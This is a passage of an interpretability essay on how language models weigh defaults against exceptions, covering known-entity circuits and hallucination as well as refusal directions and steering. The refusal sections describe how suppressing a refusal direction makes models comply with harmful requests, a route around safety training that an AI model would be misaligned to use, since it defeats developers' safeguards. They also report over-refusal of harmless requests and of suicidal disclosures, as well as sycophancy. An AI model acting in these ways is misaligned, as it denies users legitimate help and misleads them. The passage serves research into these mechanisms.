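The apology defeats the guess about Batkin in a different way than the Jordan features defeat the apology. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that the threshold is zero and that the logit for the apology equals the activation of a single "can't answer" feature.

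| | Batkin | Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Input from the chat format | +4 | +4 |
| Input from "unknown name" features | +2 | 0 |
| Input from "known entity" features | 0 | −7 |
| Total input to "can't answer" | +6 | −3 |
| Logit for the apology | 6 | 0 |
| Logit for the best sport | 3 | 7 |

In the Batkin graph, nothing lowers the sport features. Lindsey and colleagues write that the pathway to the apology outweighs them, which makes this a case of competition. The apology pathway behaves like a rebutting defeater of the guess, because it supports a rival response without weakening the reasons for guessing.

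For Jordan, the chat format still contributes +4 to "can't answer", but the known-entity features bring the total below the threshold. This is suppression, and it behaves like undercutting because the default's usual cue is present but has no effect. The test suggested in the theory section for telling undercutters from rebutters is to present the exception without the default's cue. Without the chat format, the input for Jordan would be −7 instead of −3. The feature would be off either way, so the known-entity features would make no further difference to the apology. A rebutter would lower the apology's logit even if nothing were promoting it.

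In content, however, the known-entity features are closer to a rebutter. Recognising Michael Jordan is a reason to think that one can answer the question, which directly contradicts "can't answer", whereas the red lamp only makes a red appearance less reliable. A network can therefore use an undercutting mechanism to apply a rebutting reason, so a circuit diagram alone doesn't show which kind of defeat has taken place.

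The mechanism also differs from Leitgeb's inhibition nets, in which an inhibitory link blocks one excitatory connection, however strong that connection is. Here inhibition and excitation are added together, so in the table an extra +4 from any source would reactivate "can't answer" for Jordan.

### Interventions in both directions

If known-entity features switch off the default, turning them on for Batkin should produce an answer. When the researchers did this, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. They also tested a prompt asking for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers. The model normally declined, and none of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active. Turning those features on inhibited the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features and led the model to invent an answer. The effect grew stronger as the researchers turned the features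 up further.

In the opposite experiment, inhibiting the known-answer features for Jordan sometimes led the model to reply with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". These suggest uncertainty but fall short of the apology it gave when asked about Batkin.

This second result is weaker evidence for a waiting default than it appears, because Lindsey and colleagues inhibit features by reversing them, not just by switching them off. In the table, setting the known-entity features to zero would remove the −7 and leave the default's +4. Setting them to the negative of their original value would turn the −7 into +7 and give a total of +11, more than Batkin's +6. Setting the features to zero would be a cleaner test, because reversing them promotes "can't answer" as well as removing its suppression.

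Lindsey and colleagues also report that turning on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and that the interventions with interesting effects were much stronger than the features' natural activations. They conclude that the features they identified capture only part of the mechanism.

The first difficulty may be less serious than the second. Turning on "unknown name" adds support for the default but leaves the evidence of a known entity in place, so the model should keep answering if the exception has priority. A weighted sum is also consistent with the result, because the intervention would add 2 to the Jordan column in the table and leave the total at −1. But it is equally possible that the "unknown name" features have little influence on anything, and the high intervention strengths make that harder to rule out.

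These cases also do not show how common the circuit is. The researchers chose them from the minority of prompts on which their graphs were informative, and present them as proof that such mechanisms exist in particular contexts.

### A familiar name without the fact

When a user asked for a paper by the deep learning researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Several known-answer and known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and inhibited the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the known-answer and known-entity features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

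Familiarity with the name is therefore the exception that switches off the default, but it is only a proxy for knowing the answer. A reliable system would need a further exception for questions about familiar people when the model lacks the particular fact. Because these questions are a narrower class, evidence that the fact is missing should override familiarity. In the Karpathy case, the model either had no such evidence or had evidence too weak to restore the default.

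Training a model to decline may not fix errors of this kind. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations that draw on what a model has learned about a subject from those that don't. Models were fine-tuned to decline on 1,000 examples of the second kind while keeping 1,000 correct answers unchanged. Declining generalized to new examples of that kind, but the rate fell to 28% on hallucinations that draw on knowledge of the subject. Misattributing a famous deep learning paper to a deep learning researcher seems to belong to that group. According to the study, the internal states behind these errors are specific to each subject, so training has no common pattern to attach the response to.

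### Entity features in Gemma

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found features in Gemma 2, Google's family of open models, that respond to whether an entity is familiar. They prompted the base model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for sparse autoencoder features that were active much more often on one group than the other, and kept those that separated the groups for all four types of entity. The best unknown-entity feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", while the matching known-entity feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

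Next they steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost every time, and adding the known-entity feature made it decline slightly less often. In a separate test, they altered the weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, which made the model decline much less often. The effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

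The autoencoders were trained only on the base model's activations, yet the features they found also affect the chat model. This suggests that fine-tuning connected an existing representation of familiarity to a new response. If so, the components that detect the exception formed before the behaviour they control, whereas in the Pythia models the head that suppresses copying developed after the copying did.

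Ferrando and colleagues also found an effect on attention. Certain heads carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to familiar names. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for names the model knew, so unfamiliarity can undercut recall by keeping a head from reading the name. An attribution graph, with its fixed attention patterns, would miss this. If Claude 3.5 Haiku works in the same way, the guess about Batkin may have lost support before it ever competed with the apology, and the case would involve suppression as well as competition. (A later extension of the graph method breaks down attention too.)

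They looked for information about particular questions, which could have prevented the Karpathy error, by examining questions that Gemma chat models answered instead of declining. In a 2B model, one feature, active just before the answer, separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.73. This means that a random case from one group scored higher than a random case from the other 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The model has some information about its errors before it answers, but not enough to make it decline.

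### What the features do at natural strength

The steering that made Gemma decline almost every question added a vector about twice as long as the residual stream. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the experiment on 400 questions about unknown entities, and the steering raised the rate of declining from 33% to 79%. When they instead set the unknown-entity feature to a value near the top of its natural range, only at the entity's name, the rate changed by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Pushing the feature at the same position beyond any value it normally reaches raised the rate by 12 points.

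A second experiment exchanged values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. If A is the rate of declining, the first measure is

installed share = [A(known, with the unknown question's value) − A(known)] / [A(unknown) − A(known)]

A share of 1 means that the feature's natural value alone reproduces the whole difference between the two kinds of question. The removed share is the part of the difference that disappears when the feature in the unknown question is set to its value in the known question. Che and Li measured both shares for the two published features and for directions based on the difference in average activation between known and unknown entities.

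| Representation | Installed share | Removed share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unknown-entity feature | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Gemma, known-entity feature | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Gemma, direction | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direction | 0.89 | 0.07 |

The gap for Gemma was 27.7 percentage points, so a share of 0.12 is about 3 points. None of the four single-feature effects was clearly different from zero. The directions had larger effects, so familiarity may still matter, and the published features may just be poor summaries of it.

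The opposite results for the two directions could mean that the models have opposite defaults. If a model answers only when several signs of familiarity are present, removing one sign is enough to make it decline, but adding one to an unfamiliar name isn't enough to make it answer. Llama's results fit this description, which would make declining its default, as in Claude. Gemma's results fit a model that declines only when several signs of unfamiliarity are present, which would make answering its default. Gemma's low baseline rate of declining is also consistent with this. This is a conjecture, and Che and Li suggest self-repair as another explanation for Llama's low removed share.

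*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between detecting and acting in Gemma 2 2B. Simple classifiers perfectly separated questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", from questions about real ones. But adding the direction that separates the two groups' average activations made the model decline less often, and multiplying a feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 did not change how often it declined. Directions built from the output weights for cautious or negative words worked better. The samples were small, with 20 to 55 questions per condition in most experiments, and the invented names may have been easy to detect because they were obviously strange. Che and Li also cite a 2026 replication by Caio Vicentino on a Qwen model, in which steering a single feature did not improve calibration and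 removing several features increased hallucination.

No one has reported a comparable test of Claude 3.5 Haiku's features at their natural strength. The Gemma results make it risky to assume that Claude's known-entity features have the same effect in ordinary use as when researchers turn them up.

### The commit-abstain circuit

The clearest challenge to "can't answer" as a general default comes from a study of ten other chat models. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, used questions with no definite answer, passages that don't contain the requested fact, and multi-step questions with a supporting document missing. They measured the preference for answering just before the model writes its first token:

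margin = highest logit among tokens that begin an answer − highest logit among tokens that begin an abstention

A positive margin means that the model favors answering. The sign correctly predicted whether the models would answer in 97.6% of cases. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive on 27% of the unanswerable ones.

To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues gave every attention head and MLP layer an adjustable gate between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued training twice, once with pressure to open all the gates and once with pressure to close them. They called a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open despite the closing pressure, and "abstention-promoting" if its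 gate stayed closed despite the opening pressure. Between 2.0% and 11.8% of each model's components fell into these groups (median 5.2%).

Contributions in favour of answering built up over roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually answered. After that, they turned sharply negative on questions where the model correctly abstained. Where it wrongly answered, they kept rising for longer and fell too late. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models answer when they shouldn't because a late correction fails to overturn an earlier commitment to answering. Answering is therefore the default in these models and abstention the exception, the reverse of what was found in Claude.

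The results don't show that the late components detect exceptions. A gate tends to close if its component adds more to the margin on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. An "abstention-promoting" component selected this way would, if anything, push less towards abstention on unanswerable questions, where abstention is right. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule selects components by the difference in their contribution between the two sets of questions and ignores the sign of that contribution.

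The ablations are consistent with this concern. Removing the abstention-promoting components changed 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way, but the AUROC fell by only 0.03. These components seem to raise the models' general tendency to abstain, which affects borderline cases, as the calibration reading predicts. Removing the commitment-promoting components lowered the AUROC by 0.17. It should also have made the models abstain more, but 31.7% of decisions changed from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% changed the other way. Besides promoting commitment, these components apparently carry much of the information about whether a question is answerable.

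The effects of amplifying the components fit their names better. At up to three times normal strength, the abstention-promoting group made models abstain more, and the commitment-promoting group made them answer more. At 10 times and above, amplifying the commitment-promoting group almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but amplifying the abstention-promoting group did not eliminate wrong answers even at 1,000 times.

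The study's result favours the weighted-sum reading. A small neural network given these components' separate contributions decided correctly 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points more often than the sign of the margin. Logistic regression, which is itself a weighted sum, gained 10.6 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from better weighting of information already in the models, which required no rule giving exceptions priority.

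Claude's circuit could still coexist with this pattern. When a question has no definite answer, or a passage lacks the key sentence, the names may all still be familiar. Known-entity features could then switch off a default to decline before the margin is measured. Nguyen and colleagues' method wouldn't show this, because it measures each component's total contribution.

### How a dictionary can create exceptions

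Some apparent exceptions may come from the transcoder or sparse autoencoder rather than the model. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues described a problem they called feature absorption. They found autoencoder features that seemed to mark words beginning with a certain letter but stayed off for some of those words. A feature for "words starting with S" might miss "short" because a feature specific to "short" also represents its first letter.

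The penalty on active features explains why this happens. Suppose a model represents every bird with a vector b and adds a perpendicular vector p for penguins, both of length 1. A dictionary can rebuild a penguin's activation, b + p, in two ways:

- With a "bird" feature and a "penguin" feature, each at strength 1. The total strength is 2.
- With one feature that points along b + p. Its strength is √2, or about 1.41.

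Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours it. The "bird" feature then stays off for penguins, although the model represents penguins as birds just as it does robins. A researcher would see a general feature with an exception and wrongly conclude that the cause of the default is missing for penguins.

Claude's "unknown name" features could have the same origin. If the model represents every name in much the same way, and the dictionary has separate features for famous people, the general "name" feature may be active only on the remaining names and so look like a feature for unfamiliar names. To keep the general feature off for Jordan, the dictionary would need a negative weight on the Jordan information. A graph would show that weight as an inhibitory connection, even though it would reflect how the dictionary divides up names rather than how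 the model handles them.

Absorption is a less likely explanation for the "can't answer" features, because the model's behaviour changes along with them. It apologises when asked about Batkin and answers when asked about Jordan, so something in the model must respond differently to the two names. To check the "unknown name" features, researchers could look for a general representation of names in the residual stream, without relying on the dictionary. If that representation is as strong for Jordan as for Batkin, the missing feature is an artefact. They could also train a second dictionary, since Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that dictionaries trained on the same data can learn different features.

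### Applying the five tests

Claude's circuit does well on the first test, which requires the default to be active without evidence of an exception. The direct connection from the chat format to "can't answer" doesn't depend on any name, and the model can't have memorised an apology about Batkin, who doesn't exist. A question that mentions no person or topic would isolate the default better, because Batkin's unfamiliar name also supports the "can't answer" response.

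On the second test, the circuit does better than L10H7, the copy suppressor in GPT-2 Small. Both prompts use the chat format that cues the default, but only the one about Jordan activates the known-entity features, which mark the exception. A correction for overconfidence alone wouldn't explain this pattern. The Karpathy error limits the result because it shows that the features can respond to a familiar name even when the model doesn't have the answer.

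The third test gives a split result. The features for the chat format should be just as active for Jordan as for Batkin, so the cause of the default persists. But the "can't answer" features, through which that cause affects the output, are weak or off for Jordan. On the combined-condition reading, the "can't answer" features might represent "a question about something unfamiliar", with no default to cancel. The inhibitory connections support the default reading, but a feature that takes positive input from questions and negative input from familiar names fits both readings.

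The fourth test, removal, partly restores the default. Suppressing known-answer features led to signs of uncertainty for Jordan and a refusal for Karpathy. Neither experiment shows that removing the features without also reversing them would have been enough to produce these results.

The Jordan case weakly passes the fifth test, because the "unknown name" features did not overturn the model's answer. The graded effects in the Batson and Karpathy cases, however, look more like a balance of evidence with a threshold. A better experiment would change the prompt instead of the features. A researcher could surround the question about Jordan with more and more text that usually accompanies unanswerable questions, such as a list of invented athletes, without adding anything about Jordan himself. If the model began to apologise, ordinary support for the default would have outweighed the exception.

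## Steering and refusal: when a harmful request overrides compliance

Developers train chat models to do what users ask unless the request could cause harm, so refusal is an exception to a default of compliance. In the question about Michael Batkin, Claude 3.5 Haiku's default was instead to say it couldn't answer, and it would reply only if the name seemed familiar. One model can have both defaults because not knowing an answer is a different reason to decline than the answer being harmful.

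Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or one for cleaning with ammonia, but it declines to write one for cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. This request is a narrow exception among requests for advertisements, just as penguins are an exception among birds. Neither chemical alone makes the request an exception, so the refusal has to depend on the combination.

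### A direction that makes models refuse

Much of the research on refusal starts from a single vector. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave 13 open chat models a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones. They computed the differences between each model's average activations on the two sets, then chose the difference vector that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

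When the researchers added this vector to a model's activations on harmless instructions, the model refused those too. For example, Gemma 7B normally lists three benefits of yoga for physical health when asked, but with the vector added, it declined and warned that yoga could be dangerous. When they suppressed the vector's direction instead, models became much less likely to refuse harmful requests.

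In the yoga example, the model gave a reason that would suit a harmful request. The vector may have made the model represent yoga as dangerous, or it may have triggered a stock refusal, which the model then followed with the usual kind of explanation. The two averages can't distinguish these possibilities, because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and almost none of the harmless ones. A vector computed from those averages mixes the model's representation of the request with its preparation for a response.

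### Recognising harm and refusing are separate

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses. They used two Llama chat models and one from the Qwen family. In each, they compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn and open the model's.

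At each position, the mismatched cases were compared with two averages, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted. At the end of the request, the mismatched cases mostly grouped by harmfulness, so a harmless request that the model went on to refuse was still closer to the harmless average. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by the model's response, and the same request was closer to the refused average.

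Resemblance doesn't show that either representation affects the output, so Zhao and colleagues also computed a vector at each position and steered the model with it. They needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing lead to different words. They gave the model a harmless request, such as "how to kill the lights in my room?", and asked it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. A model that represents the request as harmful should answer "Certainly", while one that only tends to refuse should favour "No". Adding the harmfulness vector moved answers from "No" to "Certainly", but the refusal vector generally left them at "No".

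The result for the refusal vector is weak evidence by itself, because the model already answered "No". Harmful requests give a better comparison, because the right answer is "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness vector changed that answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal vector did not. On harmless requests, subtracting the refusal vector tended to produce "Certainly", so the refusal vector may partly encode a preference for negative wording, whatever the question.

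Steering with the harmfulness vector also promotes refusal. In Llama 3 8B, it made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for the refusal vector, but it had a much weaker effect in the other two models. The simplest account is that the model first detects harm, which then triggers refusal, although the model can also detect harm without refusing or refuse without detecting harm.

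### How specific harms feed a general response

The study that traced the "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku also suggests how training builds this link. It followed the connections into and out of a feature for harmful requests in general. Features for particular dangerous topics, such as backdoors in the context of hacking, feed into it. These topic features are mostly active on the kind of text found in pretraining. General features like this one respond to many sorts of harmful request, typically in conversations between a user and an assistant, and feed into refusal features deeper in the model.

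Feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. The researchers therefore suggest that a model learns many separate categories of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning combines these into a general category that triggers refusal. If they are right, the model learns the features that detect the exception before it learns the response, as seems to be the case with Gemma's features for unfamiliar names.

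However, less of this may be new than the dictionaries suggest. A dictionary learns features for whatever is common in its training text, and refusals by an assistant are rare on ordinary web pages, so it would contain few refusal features even if the base model could already refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Connor Kissane and colleagues, who found that base models already refuse a substantial amount and that refusal directions from chat models carry over to them. Fine-tuning may therefore strengthen and generalise an existing response.

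Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness vectors differed more between categories of risk than refusal vectors did, which also fits the idea that many triggers share one response.

### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that one direction isn't enough to describe refusal. They used an optimiser, rather than averaged activations, to search for vectors that control refusal and leave answers to harmless requests alone. They looked for cones of such vectors, where a cone contains every mixture of a few perpendicular vectors with no negative weights, and every mixture had to control refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In smaller models, however, some vectors in the larger cones had little effect.

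Two perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism. When the researchers suppressed one refusal direction, a perpendicular one also weakened in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that suppressing either direction leave the other's strength unchanged throughout the model. Several directions per model met this condition and still controlled refusal, though each new one tended to have less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, intervening on several at once had more effect than intervening on one.

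These results show that a model can be made to refuse in several independent ways. They are weaker evidence about ordinary refusals, because optimisation selects any vector that causes refusal, whether or not the model uses it on real requests. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that they trained all their vectors towards the same target responses, which may have hidden more distinct mechanisms.

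Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 kinds of request that a model may decline for different reasons, including requests for help with crime, requests too incomplete to answer and requests that treat the model as a person. Many pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. They then steered three chat models along each direction on 200 new prompts. The table shows some of the results for Gemma 2 9B.

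| Direction computed from | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Typical wording of the refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50% | 50% | |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 100% | 97% | Stresses that it isn't human |
| Incomplete requests | 92% | 94% | Brief expressions of confusion |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 98% | 97% | Stresses that the task is impossible |
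| Requests for help with crime | 100% | 100% | Moral judgements or professional disclaimers |
| General safety violations | 100% | 100% | Mentions safety, illegality or harm |

The first row is 50% because the researchers chose the prompts that way. With steering, the model refused almost everything, so its decisions were still right only about half the time. Steering made it refuse more often without making it better at telling which requests to refuse.

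Rates near 100% leave little room for directions to differ, so the table alone would make them look more alike than they are. Joad and colleagues report much the same trade-off at weaker steering strengths, although refusals rose a little more gradually with the directions unrelated to safety. The effect also varied between models. Qwen 7B refused only 50% of harmful requests and 47% of harmless ones when steered along the direction for incomplete requests.

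Different refusal directions may have similar effects because they share sparse autoencoder features. A small core of these features was active across the different kinds of refusal, while a longer tail was specific to one or a few kinds. Each direction mixes the features differently, but all of them activate the core, and the tail affects the wording. Several exceptions, such as harm, ambiguity and impossibility, would then lead to one shared response. The core doesn't explain every refusal, though, since models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in categories unrelated to safety when the researchers suppressed the safety direction.

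Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, changed the reason a model gave for refusing, usually without stopping the refusal. They asked Gemma 2 9B about its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The model normally declines to answer, often describing itself as a language model. When they added the direction for harmful content, safety expressions such as "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random vectors of the same size produced at most 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the time.

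The opposite experiment, which added the direction for questions about the model to harmful requests, had a much smaller effect on wording. Turning up the features for harmful content on 50 harmless questions produced only 8 refusals. In one, the model declined to explain how to learn Spanish, saying that learning a language is "potentially dangerous". As with yoga, the reason came from the intervention, not the question. Each measurement of wording used only 10 prompts, and both models tested belong to the Gemma 2 family.

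So a single direction largely controls whether a model refuses, but much of what determines the reason and wording of the refusal lies outside that direction.

### What steering can prove

Adding a refusal direction at the strength used is sufficient to make the model refuse, but this doesn't show that the model normally refuses in the same way. In the table, a direction computed from incomplete requests made Gemma refuse 92% of harmful requests, but missing details are not why a model normally declines to help with a crime. If many vectors can each cause refusal, steering with one of them can't show which the model uses on a particular prompt. Joad and colleagues also chose the steering strength by its effect, aiming for at least 90% refusal of harmful requests, so that strength may not occur on ordinary text.

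Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested how far steering and normal behaviour can differ, using refusal and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering against a sycophancy direction reduced the model's average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7. They then compared pairs of runs on the same question, one with an instruction to answer sycophantically and the other with an instruction to answer normally. Replacing only the strength of the direction in the sycophantic run with its value from the normal run removed 29.73% of the difference that the instruction had made to the model's preference for sycophantic answers. Replacing the whole state at the same place removed 80.80%. The direction is therefore effective for steering sycophancy, but it carries less than a third of the effect of an ordinary instruction.

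Refusal depended much more on one direction. The researchers measured it as the log-odds that the model would begin with a refusal. The average over 64 harmful prompts was 4.943, which corresponds to odds of about 140 to 1. When they disabled about 1% of the connections that could feed the refusal direction, the score fell to −9.734. Disabling random connections instead hardly changed it. They then restored a single number at each position of the prompt, the strength of the refusal direction, and the score rose to 4.099:

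recovered share = (4.099 + 9.734) / (4.943 + 9.734) = 94.2%

This is the best evidence that refusal passes through a bottleneck, at least in this model. But the researchers selected those connections because they build up that direction, so restoring it should undo much of the damage. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu say the result doesn't show that all natural refusal is one-dimensional. They also identified later connections that carry the effect of steering to the output, but they don't claim that the model relies on the same connections without steering.

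A paired experiment like the one for sycophancy would be a stronger test. A researcher could set the strength of the refusal direction on a harmless request to its value on a matched harmful request, leaving everything else unchanged. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did not do this for refusal. When Che and Li made a similar swap with the published entity features in Gemma (see the previous section), the features had little effect at their natural strength.

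### Refusal in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and that text can also influence whether they refuse. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B in *Beyond a Single Direction*. Changing the refusal direction affected the answer much less when the model's original reasoning stayed in place than when the reasoning was absent or changed too. The written reasoning seems able to restore a refusal signal that an intervention has weakened in the activations. Reasoning written during steering also kept part of its influence after the steering stopped.

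This resembles self-repair, except that the backup is in the text the model writes. The model reads its own reasoning as input, so a sentence about possible harm can act like a new mention of the exception. A researcher who weakens the signal in the activations may therefore underestimate how much it normally contributes. The study covers only one model and doesn't establish which statements in the reasoning matter.

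Refusal is also harder to measure in such a model. Many studies count a response as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". In a set of 50 hand-labelled responses, this method identified only 36% of the refusals.

### What happens to the compliant answer

When a model refuses, something may have suppressed the compliant answer, a stronger refusal may have outcompeted it, or the model may never have begun to compute it. None of the studies reported here measures which of these happens. Most count refusals in finished responses, which would look the same in all three cases. The circuit study's log-odds compare refusal with the alternatives, so, as with "love" and "war", a fall in the alternatives could change them in the same way as a rise in refusal.

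The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku give some evidence that refusal and compliance compete. On a plainly dangerous request, features for the topic combine with features for user-assistant dialogue to activate features for harmful requests and refusals, which make "I" more likely as the first word of the response. But the researchers traced the graph back from "I", because Claude's refusals very often start with it, so the graph would leave out anything that makes the opening of a compliant answer less likely. In another case, the model began to comply with an unusual prompt and then declined at the start of a new sentence. The researchers describe competing circuits for complying and refusing in that case, which is more direct evidence of competition, though from a single prompt.

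Refusal may only require a change to the opening words of the response. After "I apologize", the likely continuations are those of an apology, so no component has to lower the logits of the words in the harmful answer. Changing the logits of one token could therefore override a whole page of text. In "All's fair in love and", by contrast, the override has to act on the prediction of the disputed word itself.

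Researchers could test how a harmful request overrides compliance by using pairs of requests that are as similar as possible except that one is harmful. For each request, they would measure the logits of compliant openings relative to the vocabulary average, and the activity of features that normally prepare the content of the answer. Lower logits for compliant openings on the harmful request would indicate suppression. If those logits stayed the same and the content features remained active, the refusal would have won by competition. If the content features never became active, the request's harmfulness would have undercut the answer before it formed.

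### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses to explain how to "kill the lights" is applying the exception too broadly. Zhao and colleagues used their harmfulness measure to classify harmless requests that the models had refused. It marked 100% of them as harmless in Llama 2, 78.5% in Llama 3 and 91.6% in Qwen 2, so the information that could have prevented the refusal was usually present at the end of the request. Zhao and colleagues take this as support for an earlier suggestion that superficial features of a harmless request can trigger refusal.

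A reasoner who gives priority to specific information would not treat "kill the lights" as harmful, because "the lights" shows that "kill" means "turn off." If the word "kill" triggers refusal by a route that bypasses the model's representation of harm, "the lights" may have no effect. Over-refusal would then be a case where refusal, itself an exception to compliance, needs its own exception, much as familiarity with the name needed a further check in the question about Andrej Karpathy.

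The same measure classified 93.9% of the harmful requests that the models wrongly accepted as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen 2. Many failures to refuse in the two newer models may therefore happen because the model doesn't detect the harm, and the link from detection to refusal may be working normally.

Over-refusal can have serious consequences. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) examined how eight models respond when people disclose suicidal thoughts. Such a disclosure is not a request for harmful help, and suicide prevention guidance recommends acknowledging the person's distress, staying engaged and connecting them with support. Phi-4-mini still refused or failed to engage with 20.9% to 28.4% of disclosures, depending on the dataset. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 9.5% to 18.9%, and most of the other models rarely refused.

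To see whether the ordinary refusal mechanism was responsible, Goel and colleagues computed a refusal direction from general instructions, leaving out any about suicide or self-harm. The direction helped predict which disclosures a model would refuse, and suppressing it made refusals less common. The models may therefore be treating people in distress as if they had made a harmful request.

But replies did not reliably become safer when refusals fell. In several cases, suppressing the direction increased the share of replies that an automated judge flagged as risky. Telling the models that a message expressed suicidal thoughts also made them engage more without reliably reducing the risk. A response protocol developed with clinicians reduced both refusals and risk. Removing a mistaken exception only restores the default, which here is a general attempt to be helpful, but these messages need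 a specific response that differs from both compliance and refusal.

### How refusal does on the five tests

Compliance easily passes the first test. Chat models answer harmless requests that they can't have memorised, so following instructions is a general tendency. Claude's "can't answer" features complicate this, because every conversation pushes them somewhat towards activating.

The evidence on the second test is mostly favourable. Harm features respond to the content of a request, and adding the harmfulness vector can cause a refusal, whereas a general correction for overconfidence would not depend on harm. But over-refusal shows that things other than harm can also trigger refusal. A full test would hold the harm constant and vary the strength of the model's tendency to comply, which none of these studies does.

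On the third test, the user's instruction is still in the prompt when a model refuses, but it is not known whether the instruction still promotes a compliant answer. There is better evidence that the trigger for refusal can persist when a model complies. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the models represented those requests as harmful almost as strongly as before. This resembles the overrides in the section on training, where fine-tuning changed a behaviour but left its source in place.

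Refusal passes the fourth test because models comply when researchers suppress the refusal direction. This result counts against a simple combined-condition reading, under which no compliant answer would return. But it doesn't show that a compliant answer was already present in the original run, since the model may start computing one only because of the intervention.

The fifth test requires adding ordinary reasons to help while leaving the harm unchanged. None of these studies does this in a controlled way, but Zhao and colleagues provide indirect evidence from prompts that led models to accept harmful requests. In some cases the model no longer represented the request as harmful, so the exception no longer applied. In others the harmfulness representation was still strong and only the refusal signal was weak. A model that gave the exception strict priority would have refused in those cases.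 The model's compliance could come from a weighted sum in which something else in the prompt outweighed the harm, or from a refusal mechanism that needs other cues besides harm.
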